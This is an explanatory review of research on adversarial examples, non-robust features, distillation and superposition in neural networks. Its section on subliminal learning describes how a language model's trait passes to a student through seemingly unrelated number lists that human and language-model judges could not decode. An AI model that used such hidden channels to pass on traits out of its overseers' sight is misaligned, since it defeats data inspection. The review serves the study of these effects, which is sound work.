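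### Images with the wrong labels

The control images in the last row mostly looked like the randomly chosen second image, so their labels seemed wrong to people, but a network trained on them still reached 87.7% accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues then made the labels wrong in a more controlled way. They took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, chose a target class for each training image, and searched for a small change that made the network give that class. They labelled the altered image with the target class and added it to a new training set. They limited each change to a distance of 0.5, which is about 2 brightness steps out of 255 for each number in the image if spread evenly. A person would therefore see, for example, an ordinary dog with the label "ship".

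They made two such sets. For one, they drew each target class at random from all the classes. For the other, they used a fixed permutation that gave every class the label of the next class in a list, so every cat was labeled "deer". They trained new networks on each set and tested them on unaltered photographs with the true labels. They also did this with Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad groups, such as dogs and insects. The last column shows the results when they used a robust network instead of the ordinary one to make the changes.

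| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, changes made with a robust network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 95.3% | 96.6% | |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% | 25.2% |
| Fixed permutation | 43.7% | 64.4% | 5.8% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet scores are harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes. On a newer test set for CIFAR-10, the networks trained on random targets and on the permutation scored 55% and 44%, respectively, so the results do not depend on one heavily used set of test images.

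The permuted set gave lower accuracy, but it is the stronger test. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why with an example. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a small change to an image can move it by 0.1. With random targets, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs. The change can raise the feature to 1.1 in the cats and −0.9 in the dogs, for an average of +0.1. Images labelled "dog" likewise average −0.1. This visible difference between cats and dogs therefore still predicts the label slightly, and in the right direction, so a new network could learn from it without using any non-robust features.

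With only these two classes, the permutation labels every dog "cat" and every cat "dog". The images labelled "cat" now have a value of about −0.9 for this feature, so a network that learned it would get ordinary cats and dogs wrong. Since the visible features now favour the wrong answer, a network that does well on ordinary cats and dogs must have learned something else that outweighs those features.

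The results with the robust network support this reasoning. Small changes seldom alter a robust network's answer, so they should add little non-robust signal. Random targets still gave 25.2% accuracy, which the leak could explain, while the permutation gave 5.8%, worse than guessing. The network trained on the robust network's permuted set had learned the visible features, since it gave the permuted label (such as "deer" for a cat) to 65.5% of the ordinary test images. The network trained on the ordinary network's permuted set gave the permuted label to only 16.2% and the true label to 43.7%.

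*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images and finds useful non-robust features there too. In all this work, "useful" means only that the features help predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built images that kept only the features of an ordinary classifier or only those of a robust one. They trained networks on these images with four methods, three of which use no labels (one has the network fill in hidden parts of an image), and tested what each network had learned by training a simple classifier on top. For CIFAR-10, the robust images gave at least 79% of the accuracy that real images gave with the same method, while the non-robust images gave as little as 31%. The non-robust features do predict labels, but they came from a network trained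 on labels and may be tied to that kind of training.

### Wallace's objection

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) objected that the adversarial changes were not needed. He trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it classified 63.1% of the test images correctly. He ran it on the 50,000 training images, threw out every image it got right, and labelled the remaining 18,768 with its wrong answers. He then trained a new network from random weights on only these unaltered, mislabelled images, and it classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

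All 18,768 labels are wrong for their photographs, but they accurately record how the first network behaves. A new network that fully reproduced this behaviour would score 63.1%. Wallace therefore calls the process distillation, which means training one network (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). On this view, adversarial changes are just one way to get wrong answers from a teacher.

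In his second experiment, Wallace ran a teacher that recognised handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy on small pictures of clothing and used its answers as labels, such as "8" for a dress. A student trained only on the clothing and these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits. When he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match those of the digits, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

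For the third, he placed 32 points at random in a square with sides of length 1, gave each point one of two labels at random, and trained a small network until it classified all of them correctly. He then searched for shifts of up to 0.12 along each axis that changed the network's answer, and trained a second network on the shifted points, labeled with the first network's wrong answers. The second network gave the original label to 23 of the 32 original points. Random guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time. Since the labels were random, there was no general rule to learn, so the second network had partly recovered the boundary that the first had fitted to its own training points.

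### Can only useful features pass to the student?

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had proposed this kind of distillation all along. Their experiments worked even when the student had a different design from the teacher, so the student must have learned the teacher's features rather than copied its weights. For example, a teacher that answers "frog" whenever the background is green will label a horse on grass "frog". A student trained on that label learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it recognise real ones. If the teacher instead relied on a quirk unrelated to the true labels, the student would learn the quirk and fail on ordinary photographs.

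This argument has a gap, because a student given enough answers might recover the teacher's whole rule, including the useful features, even if those answers depended on quirks. For example, a few points are enough to determine a straight boundary. Engstrom and colleagues considered this possibility but thought deep networks were too flexible for it. They cited a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its answers to random noise.

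Later experiments suggest that failure is less general. In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) trained students from random weights on a teacher's outputs for cropped, rotated and recoloured pieces of a single picture. With a picture of animals, a student reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the teacher's outputs for the real training images. A student trained on pieces of a noise image reached 69.3%. The training targets were usually the teacher's probabilities for every class, but a student trained only on the teacher's top answer still reached 91.9%. In *Knowledge distillation* (2021), a student trained on photographs of food that a teacher had scored as pet breeds identified pets with roughly 30% accuracy.

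Preetum Nakkiran provides better support for Engstrom and colleagues. He built a mislabelled dataset that agrees with a teacher's answers but does not teach a student to classify ordinary images, as the permuted set does. This difference makes sense if the answers in the permuted set depend on useful features and the answers in his do not, whereas calling the process distillation does not explain it.

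Wallace's experiments show that a network's errors carry usable information with or without adversarial changes. They don't settle how much of the 43.7% came from the altered pixels and how much from recovering other parts of the teacher's rule. But they give no reason to think that the features are useless. In his square, the test points were the ones the teacher had memorised, and no student could have expected to beat 50% on new points with random labels. The CIFAR-10 test images were new to both teacher and student, so the teacher must have passed on some features that predict labels beyond the training set.

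### Invisible features without a teacher

In another comment on the work, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer considered the result a special case of networks' general dependence on superficial correlations, which also produces shortcuts. As an example, they described networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs filtered to leave only very fine detail. These images look plain grey to people, yet the networks classified 50% of them correctly. The experiment used no adversarial search and no labels from another network, so Wallace's objection does not apply. Like the permuted set, it is evidence that photographs contain useful features people do not see, but it is simpler.

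Hendrycks and Gilmer also pointed out that adversarial training can make a network worse at handling other changes. For example, it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. A feature that survives small pixel changes may not survive fog, so whether it counts as robust depends on which changes the researcher allows in the second definition. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study a wider range of changes. They added that most researchers had treated this kind of fragility as a defect that better models would not have. If it comes from features that improve accuracy, better training on the same task does not push a network to drop them.

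### Outputs that only a near-copy can use

Wallace's students and Asano and Saeed's students started from their own random weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a form of distillation in which the result can depend entirely on the starting weights. They called it subliminal learning because the student acquires a trait of the teacher from outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated their simplest experiment with 100 random seeds.

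Kitkana and Arora used a network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on 50,000 handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The three extra outputs changed anyway, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student started with the same weights the teacher had before training. Kitkana and Arora then trained the student to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Its training included no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs. On real digits, the student's own digit outputs were right 55% of the time on average, ranging from 26% to 76% across seeds.

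The reason is easiest to see if teacher and student each take a single small training step. Let *L* be the loss on digits and ∇*L* the list of its slopes with respect to the weights. The teacher's step is Δ = −*a*∇*L*, where *a* is a small positive number. For a given noise image, let *J* be the table that shows how strongly each weight affects each extra output. The teacher's step changes its extra outputs by about *J*Δ. The student still has the starting weights, so *J*Δ is also the gap that it has to close. To reduce half the squared gap, gradient descent changes the student's weights by *s* = *bJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *b* is another small positive number. Since ∇*L* = −Δ/*a*, the student's loss on digits changes by about

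∇*L* · *s* = −(*b*/*a*) ‖*J*Δ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the loss on digits falls or stays the same, whatever the noise looks like.

The calculation does not guarantee that the effect lasts over the many steps of real training. Kitkana and Arora found that about 78% of the student's steps pointed in a direction that reduced the loss on digits, though only slightly. When they removed this part of each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%, the level of guessing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a student allowed to adjust only its biases also stays close to 10%.

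If the student starts from different weights, the gap mostly reflects the difference between two sets of random numbers, and closing it does not necessarily help with digits. Training on the extra outputs also leaves the connections from the last hidden layer to the digit outputs unchanged. The teacher's hidden layers began training by adapting to the teacher's own initial values for these connections, so a student with different random values would produce meaningless digit outputs even if it matched the extra outputs perfectly. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, measured 75.16% accuracy with shared initial weights and 9.52% with different ones, compared with 8.37% for a student without any distillation.

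Starting weights therefore help separate two kinds of information. A student with fresh weights can learn from a teacher's mistakes only if the mistakes reflect patterns that another network can pick up. If the student then does well on new photographs, those patterns must be present in the data. The extra outputs for noise mainly reflect how training changed one particular set of weights, so only a student that starts with that set can use them to classify digits.

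The best kind of input differs too. The students in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* learned more from noise than from real digits, perhaps because noise reveals the effects of more of the weights. Asano and Saeed's students learned less from noise than from pictures of a city or of animals, which share shapes and textures with the test photographs. The two papers used different networks and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

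### Subliminal learning in language models

With language models, the separation is less clean. In the best-known version of the experiment, a teacher with a strong preference for some animal writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on them acquires the preference. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, a model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of its answers before this training and in 91.1% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect.

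In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models called Pythia and varied what the teacher and student had in common. A run passed their test if the student's probability of naming the animal rose above that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs passed, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Shared weights were therefore not necessary in these experiments, but they made the effect far larger.

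Some of the signal also lies in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the teacher's lists with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. The Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, though students from another model family, OLMo, acquired only 5% to 36%.

Subliminal learning in language models can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on. It also largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. One student named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training and 12.9% without any. Tang and colleagues did see the effect in a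 Pythia model after adjusting all its weights, so the first limit does not always hold.

### Information that people cannot read

A list of numbers might carry a preference through associations that people could in principle discover. For example, a model that likes cats might produce extra nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. Noise should drown out meaningful associations and weaken the effect, but the preference rose 1.9 times as much as it did without noise in one model and 1.3 times as much in another. They conclude that accidental connections shared by teacher and student carry much of the signal. This would explain their report that Cloud and colleagues could not identify the preference from the data, even with language models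 as judges.

Errors can thus contain information that a person cannot recognize. Someone looking at the permuted CIFAR-10 images would see that all the cats were labelled "deer" and would probably conclude that the labels were useless for training a classifier. Training a fresh network on the images and testing it on ordinary photographs is a better way to check, but the resulting accuracy figure doesn't identify the useful feature.

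To find that out, researchers may need to examine a network as well as the data. Hadley and Gultepe had limited success doing this. For some teachers, they had created the preference by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal signals. They calculated the direction in which training on the teacher's number lists would shift the original model's internal signals, and found that it correlated with the steering vector. This method requires access to the original model and some idea of which preferences to look for.

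## Which failures come from learned features, and which are accidents of one trained model?

New networks trained on the permuted CIFAR-10 images learned to recognise ordinary photographs, which suggests that the small changes in those images carried features that predict real labels. Other adversarial changes may work differently, because the weights of any one network also have accidental quirks. An attack that exploits a quirk is not evidence of a feature that other networks would learn from the same data.

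### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to build adversarial examples that rely only on quirks of one trained model. An ordinary attack changes an image in the direction that most lowers the network's loss for a chosen target class. If the attack is meant to make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane, this direction may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Blue helps to predict aeroplanes, so the attack adds a useful feature along with any other changes it makes.

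To keep useful features out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same data, with the same design but new random starting weights. Let *x* be the image, *y* its true class and *t* the target class. An ordinary attack lowers L(*f*, *x*, *t*), the attacked network's loss for the target. Nakkiran's attack lowered

L(*f*, *x*, *t*) + average over *i* of L(*f*ᵢ, *x*, *y*),

where the *f*ᵢ are the ten other networks. The first term is small when the attacked network answers "aeroplane", and the second is small when the other ten still answer "dog". Making the picture bluer would probably push all eleven networks towards "aeroplane", so the second term discourages it.

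This attack changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 and succeeded 98.6% of the time, about as often as an ordinary attack (99.6%). Nakkiran then gave the altered images to a newly trained network that had not been used to make them. It chose the target class for 0.8% of these images, compared with 52.1% of those from the ordinary attack.

He also repeated the permuted-label experiment. A student trained on ordinary attacks gave the true label to 23.7% of unaltered test photographs and the permuted label to 40.4%. A student trained on the new attacks gave the true label to 2.5% and the permuted label to 75.9%. It had learned to call cats "deer" because the training images labeled "deer" looked like cats.

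This experiment does not rule out that the attack added faint dog features that hid some aeroplane features from the student, since the second term also rewards changes that make the ten networks surer of "dog". Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random target classes, where dog features barely predict the label and so could not hide other features. Their student scored 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while a student trained on ordinary attacks with random targets scored 62.0%. The new attacks evidently contained very little for a student to learn.

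Nakkiran's adversarial examples did not transfer and taught the student nothing, so not every adversarial example works by adding a useful feature of the target class. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful features cause some of the vulnerability. They had also plotted how much networks learn from adversarial examples against how often the examples transfer, and Nakkiran's result fell on the trend line.

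A network can be fragile even on a task that a simple rule would solve robustly. Nakkiran made images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise in the pixels, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a rule based on overall brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. Changes of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost all test images, though it had been robust after one pass through the training data. Nakkiran attributes the fragility to the wrong labels, which the network can fit only if its output changes sharply over tiny distances.

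### Sorting attacks with an ensemble

Nakkiran built quirk-based attacks on purpose. Crawford and colleagues wanted to know how many ordinary attacks are of this kind, which they call adversarial bugs. Their test assumes that networks trained from different random seeds learn much the same features from the same data. If a change to an image alters one of those features, the other networks should react to it. The test has four steps:

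1. Train four more networks exactly as the attacked network was trained, but from other random seeds.
2. Average the four networks' class probabilities, once for the original image and once for the altered one.
3. Measure the Jensen–Shannon distance between these two averages.
4. Divide it by the average distance between two unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the target class.

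For two lists of probabilities *p* and *q* with midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

√( ½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) ).

It is zero when the lists are identical and largest when they have no class in common. The fourth step is needed because more confident networks produce larger distances between any two classes.

Suppose the four networks on average give an ordinary dog a 95% probability of being a dog and 5% of being a cat, and the reverse for an ordinary cat. The distance between these two predictions is 0.70. If an attack makes its target network classify the dog as a cat but only lowers the other networks' probability for "dog" to 90%, the distance is 0.068 and the score is 0.068/0.70, or about 0.10. If the same attack lowers their probability for "dog" to 30%, the score is 0.72. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the other networks'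 predictions about as much as replacing the dog with a real cat would.

Crawford and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They scored only the successful attacks.

| Largest change to each number | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | Adversarially trained network: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained network: successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
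| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | | |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | | |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most of the weakest successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs, and almost none of the strongest were. But few attacks succeed at 1/255. Given the network's 94.1% accuracy on unaltered images, bugs affected roughly 18% of all test images at 1/255 and roughly 36% at 3/255, even though they made up a smaller share of the successful attacks at 3/255.

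The network may still have bugs within 8/255, despite the 0.2% score at that distance. Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples at the same strength almost every time. An ordinary attack keeps lowering the loss after it has fooled the network, and when larger changes are allowed, it evidently ends up altering features of the data. The score therefore describes only what one attack found, and another attack on the same network could find a very different mixture of bugs and features.

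### Two checks on the test

If an attack alters a feature of the data, its effect should survive the small random changes that the network was trained to ignore. Crawford and colleagues tested this on attacks of up to 16/255, using flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts that they had also used in training. After these changes, 95.1% of the ordinary attacks still produced the target label. Only 3.9% of the attacks built by Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% reverted to the label of the source image. This test involves only the attacked network, so its result does not depend on the assumption about other seeds.

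They also tried a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. The loss rose steeply in every direction around the bugs they examined, and they suspected that this method would remove such spots. At 1/255, it cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The smallest change that altered features of the data had an average distance of 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Since the method reduced one kind of weakness but not the other, the two probably have different causes.

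### Where the test can go wrong

The assumption that different seeds lead to similar features is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where earlier work found that networks of this type learn similar boundaries between classes. It is less safe for other datasets. When D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies disagreed on about a quarter of them. If only one copy learns a useful feature, an attack on that feature will get a low score and look like a bug. Crawford and colleagues accept that the test may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs. They also think that bugs and feature-based attacks lie on a continuum, so 0.10 is a convenient cut-off rather than a natural boundary.

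The opposite mistake is also possible, because networks that differ only in their seeds may share a weakness that comes from their common design or training method. An attack on that weakness would get a high score. Comparing networks that differ in more ways could reveal the mistake.

Li and colleagues found non-robust features much less useful in training without labels, and they give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They compare such features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone adds to the training images of one class. The pattern predicts the label but has nothing to do with the objects in that class. They would therefore call a feature truly useful only if it helps under every training method.

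Attacks on a ResNet-50 trained with labels transferred well to networks of other designs also trained with labels, but poorly to a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning. Contrastive learning uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar outputs for different versions of the same photograph.

This is a stricter standard of usefulness than the one Ilyas and colleagues used. A faint pattern that separates cats from dogs has almost no effect on the error of a network trained to fill in missing pixels, so that training does little to make the network learn it. Given this finding, a high ensemble score is evidence only of a pattern that networks learn from these images when they train on labels, and perhaps not when they train in other ways.

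Li and colleagues also questioned whether robust features alone can make a network robust. They trained networks on images rebuilt from a robust network's features, then attacked the trained networks with image changes of up to 4/255. Under attack, accuracy was 3.5% for networks trained with labels and 0.2% for those trained with contrastive learning. They inferred that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

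Bugs don't explain most of the successful attacks on a network trained on rebuilt images, even though this training may offer no protection against them. If bugs were the explanation, most of these attacks should get low scores, but Crawford and colleagues found that at 8/255 only 9.6% scored below 0.10. Most of the attacks were therefore altering features of the data. When the researchers rebuilt the images again from this new network's features, the results resembled images built from an ordinary network. Their explanation is that a robust feature can be a combination of many non-robust ones, and ordinary training can learn the parts separately. This answers the argument about rebuilt images, but not the finding about other training methods.

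### How small changes add up

The ensemble test can identify attacks that alter shared features, but it doesn't explain why such small changes are enough. One proposed explanation concerns how a network stores features. A layer with 20 neurons outputs 20 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 20-dimensional space. A network can represent a feature as a direction in this space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. If two directions are at right angles, a later layer can read one feature without picking up the other. At most 20 directions can all be at right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly at right angles.

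Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do store more features than a layer has dimensions, which they call superposition. In one of their models, five features shared two dimensions, with directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The price is interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. The reading of feature 1 is

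*r*₁ = *x*₁ + *ε*₂*x*₂ + *ε*₃*x*₃ + … ,

where *x*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j* and *ε*ⱼ is its overlap with feature 1. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Few features are then present at once, and the network can learn a threshold that removes small readings.

Now suppose that 200 other features each overlap with feature 1 by 0.1, and an adversary shifts each of them by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the reading. The reading moves by

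200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1,

as much as if feature 1 had gone from absent to fully present. If the 200 shifts had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the reading would typically move by about √200 × 0.005, or 0.07. A threshold of 0.2 would remove that entirely but would barely affect the adversary's 1.

How much smaller the adversary's change is than a direct change to feature 1 depends on how one measures size. The largest shift to any feature is 0.05, one twentieth of the shift needed in feature 1 alone. The overall distance is √200 × 0.05, or about 0.71, which is not much less than the distance of 1 for changing feature 1 directly.

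Elhage and colleagues tested their toy models with attacks up to a tenth as large as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Unlike the fragility in Nakkiran's black and white images, this vulnerability might persist even with unlimited training data, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features. The researchers were hesitant to say how much this effect matters in real networks.

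### Testing the explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 small models to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Vulnerability dipped where the models stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. The effect also ran in reverse, since adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

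Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's signals from a few of many candidate features, and reasoned that more superposition would make the signals harder to rebuild. In ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the rebuilding error was lower for more robust networks. This fits their account, but signals that vary mainly in a few directions might also be easy to rebuild regardless of overlap between features.

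Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived what individual attacks should look like if they exploit interference. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The researchers could therefore recalculate the correct answer after every attack. Their network was linear and had fewer dimensions than classes. Let *W* be the table of weights that turns the input into the layer's signal, and let *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ be the directions along which the network reads the source and target classes. For a given size, the change δ that most favours the target over the source is proportional to

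*W*ᵀ(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ).

An attack changes each input number according to how much that number's direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes, so it also changes the evidence for a third class if that class's direction overlaps with the difference. Attacks found by an ordinary search closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 would mean the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example failed.

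The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the researchers made evidence for certain classes tend to appear together, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. In the ensemble test, an attack that exploits interference could therefore look like either a bug or a shared feature, depending on how tightly the data constrain the arrangement.

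Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. In one case, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between classes. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the uninvolved classes was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they shared ten.

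If crowding in that layer were the main cause of vulnerability, the networks with ten dimensions should have been much harder to fool. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that robustness to attack was low and roughly the same at every width. Interference in earlier layers could explain this, but so could something else, and the experiment measured overlap only at the output.

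### Does superposition compete with the feature account?

Ilyas and colleagues' account and the superposition account can both be true, because the first concerns what an attack exploits in the photographs and the second concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A reading of "car" that includes some interference predicts the label on ordinary photographs, but a small change to the photograph can reverse it, so it meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Superposition would then be one cause of non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues take roughly this view, suggesting that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with directions that decide the class.

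This is also relevant to Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that matches it on all the real data and differs only elsewhere. The definition therefore can't be used to determine whether the fragility comes from the photographs or the network.

The permuted-label results help answer that question. Another commenter, Gabriel Goh, described a feature that mixes a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one, as interference from irrelevant features would produce. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that an attack would change only the useless part of such a feature, so students trained on the permuted set would have failed on ordinary photographs. The students did not fail.

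Gorton and Lewis can accommodate this result because they propose that the interfering features are themselves useful. That is plausible if networks store related features close together, as the vision transformers did with classes that look alike. But superposition then explains the permuted-label result only in combination with the feature account. Their proposal also doesn't change how to interpret Hendrycks and Gilmer's finding, because the fine detail that let networks classify grey-looking photographs is in the photographs, however a network stores it.

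In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two accounts directly by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. To test this, Elimadi trained small 20-dimensional models on 30 strong features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 faint ones, multiplied by 0.2, and counted the faint ones as non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity tested, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 faint features. At the two highest levels, a model with ordinary training kept all 100 features.

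The perfect match is due in large part to the experiment's design. At these strengths, the permitted attack was about twice as large as all the faint features in a typical input combined, so a model could hardly have reconstructed them reliably. The models also had no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here just means faint. The experiment shows that the proposed chain can operate, but not that it explains robust image classifiers.

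Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes does the opposite. They used a sparse autoencoder to estimate each feature's share *p*ᵢ of a layer's total activity, and calculated the effective number of features as

*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Four features with equal shares count as 4, while four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

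Adversarial training increased the number of features up to twofold on tasks with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the later ones gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one without it has to lose some.

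This contradicts the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition, as well as any general version of Elimadi's chain. It is weaker evidence against interference as a cause of adversarial examples, because the measure counts features without recording which ones overlap, and Gorton and Lewis's toy models had already shown that the arrangement matters. The count also depends on how well the autoencoder identifies the features, and the autoencoder's settings can change the result.

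Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions are linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but that it is still unclear how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks. A direct test would reduce superposition in a real classifier without changing its data or using adversarial training. If the classifier stayed just as easy to fool, fragile features in the photographs or accidents of its weights would be more likely causes. Gorton and Lewis wanted to run such a test on ResNet-18 but had no method for controlling superposition in a real network.

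## Could the patterns behind the failures be artefacts?

If a network is easy to fool because its internal features overlap, the weakness comes neither from the photographs alone nor from chance in one training run. Patterns that arise this way may be artefacts. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raised this possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), and he thought researchers had overlooked it because they assumed that every pattern is either signal or noise.

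### Buckner's argument

Many researchers had suspected that adversarial examples exploit noise that networks pick up from their training images. The permuted-label experiment counts against this, and Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the patterns belong to the data. Buckner accepts their results but not the step from "predictive" to "a property of the world". His argument has five parts:

1. A pattern can predict something without being a property of it.
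2. Artefacts are often predictive in this way.
3. People who don't know where an artefact comes from can draw false conclusions from it, while people who do know can correct for it or use it.
4. Testing a pattern on held-out data shows only whether it predicts, so this can't distinguish an artefact from a property of the world.
5. Discarding every unexplained pattern therefore risks losing useful information, and relying on one risks mistakes, so researchers need to find out how networks produce these patterns.

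A lens flare illustrates the first three parts. It shows where the light source is and how bright it is, but its shape and colour depend largely on the lens. Viewers know how flares arise, so they are rarely misled.

Buckner illustrates the fourth part with an example from his own life. When he lived in Germany, one of his cycling routes went through a forest where sunlight flickered between the trees. The flicker reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had no other visual migraines in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through this forest on a sunny day. The prediction would have held on new rides too. But nobody would call the aura a property of the forest, because his visual system produced it in response to the light.

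The argument shows that predictive features could be artefacts, but it gives no evidence that any particular feature is one. Buckner says only that such artefacts in a network's late layers are possible and perhaps likely. It's also unclear what a feature would be an artefact of. A lens flare is in the photograph but not in the scene, and the fine detail that let networks classify grey-looking photographs might come from the objects or from how cameras and compression software record them.

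### Grue and natural features

Buckner compares the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some time *t* or blue after it. If *t* lies in the future, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. These emeralds fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the statements differ on what color emeralds will be after *t*. Goodman asked why scientists should investigate the first statement and ignore the second.

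Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue before *t* or green after it, would have to define "green" as "grue before *t* but bleen afterwards". The date in the definition of "grue" therefore doesn't show that the word is contrived. Goodman concluded that people favour "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classifying things, which might be a historical accident.

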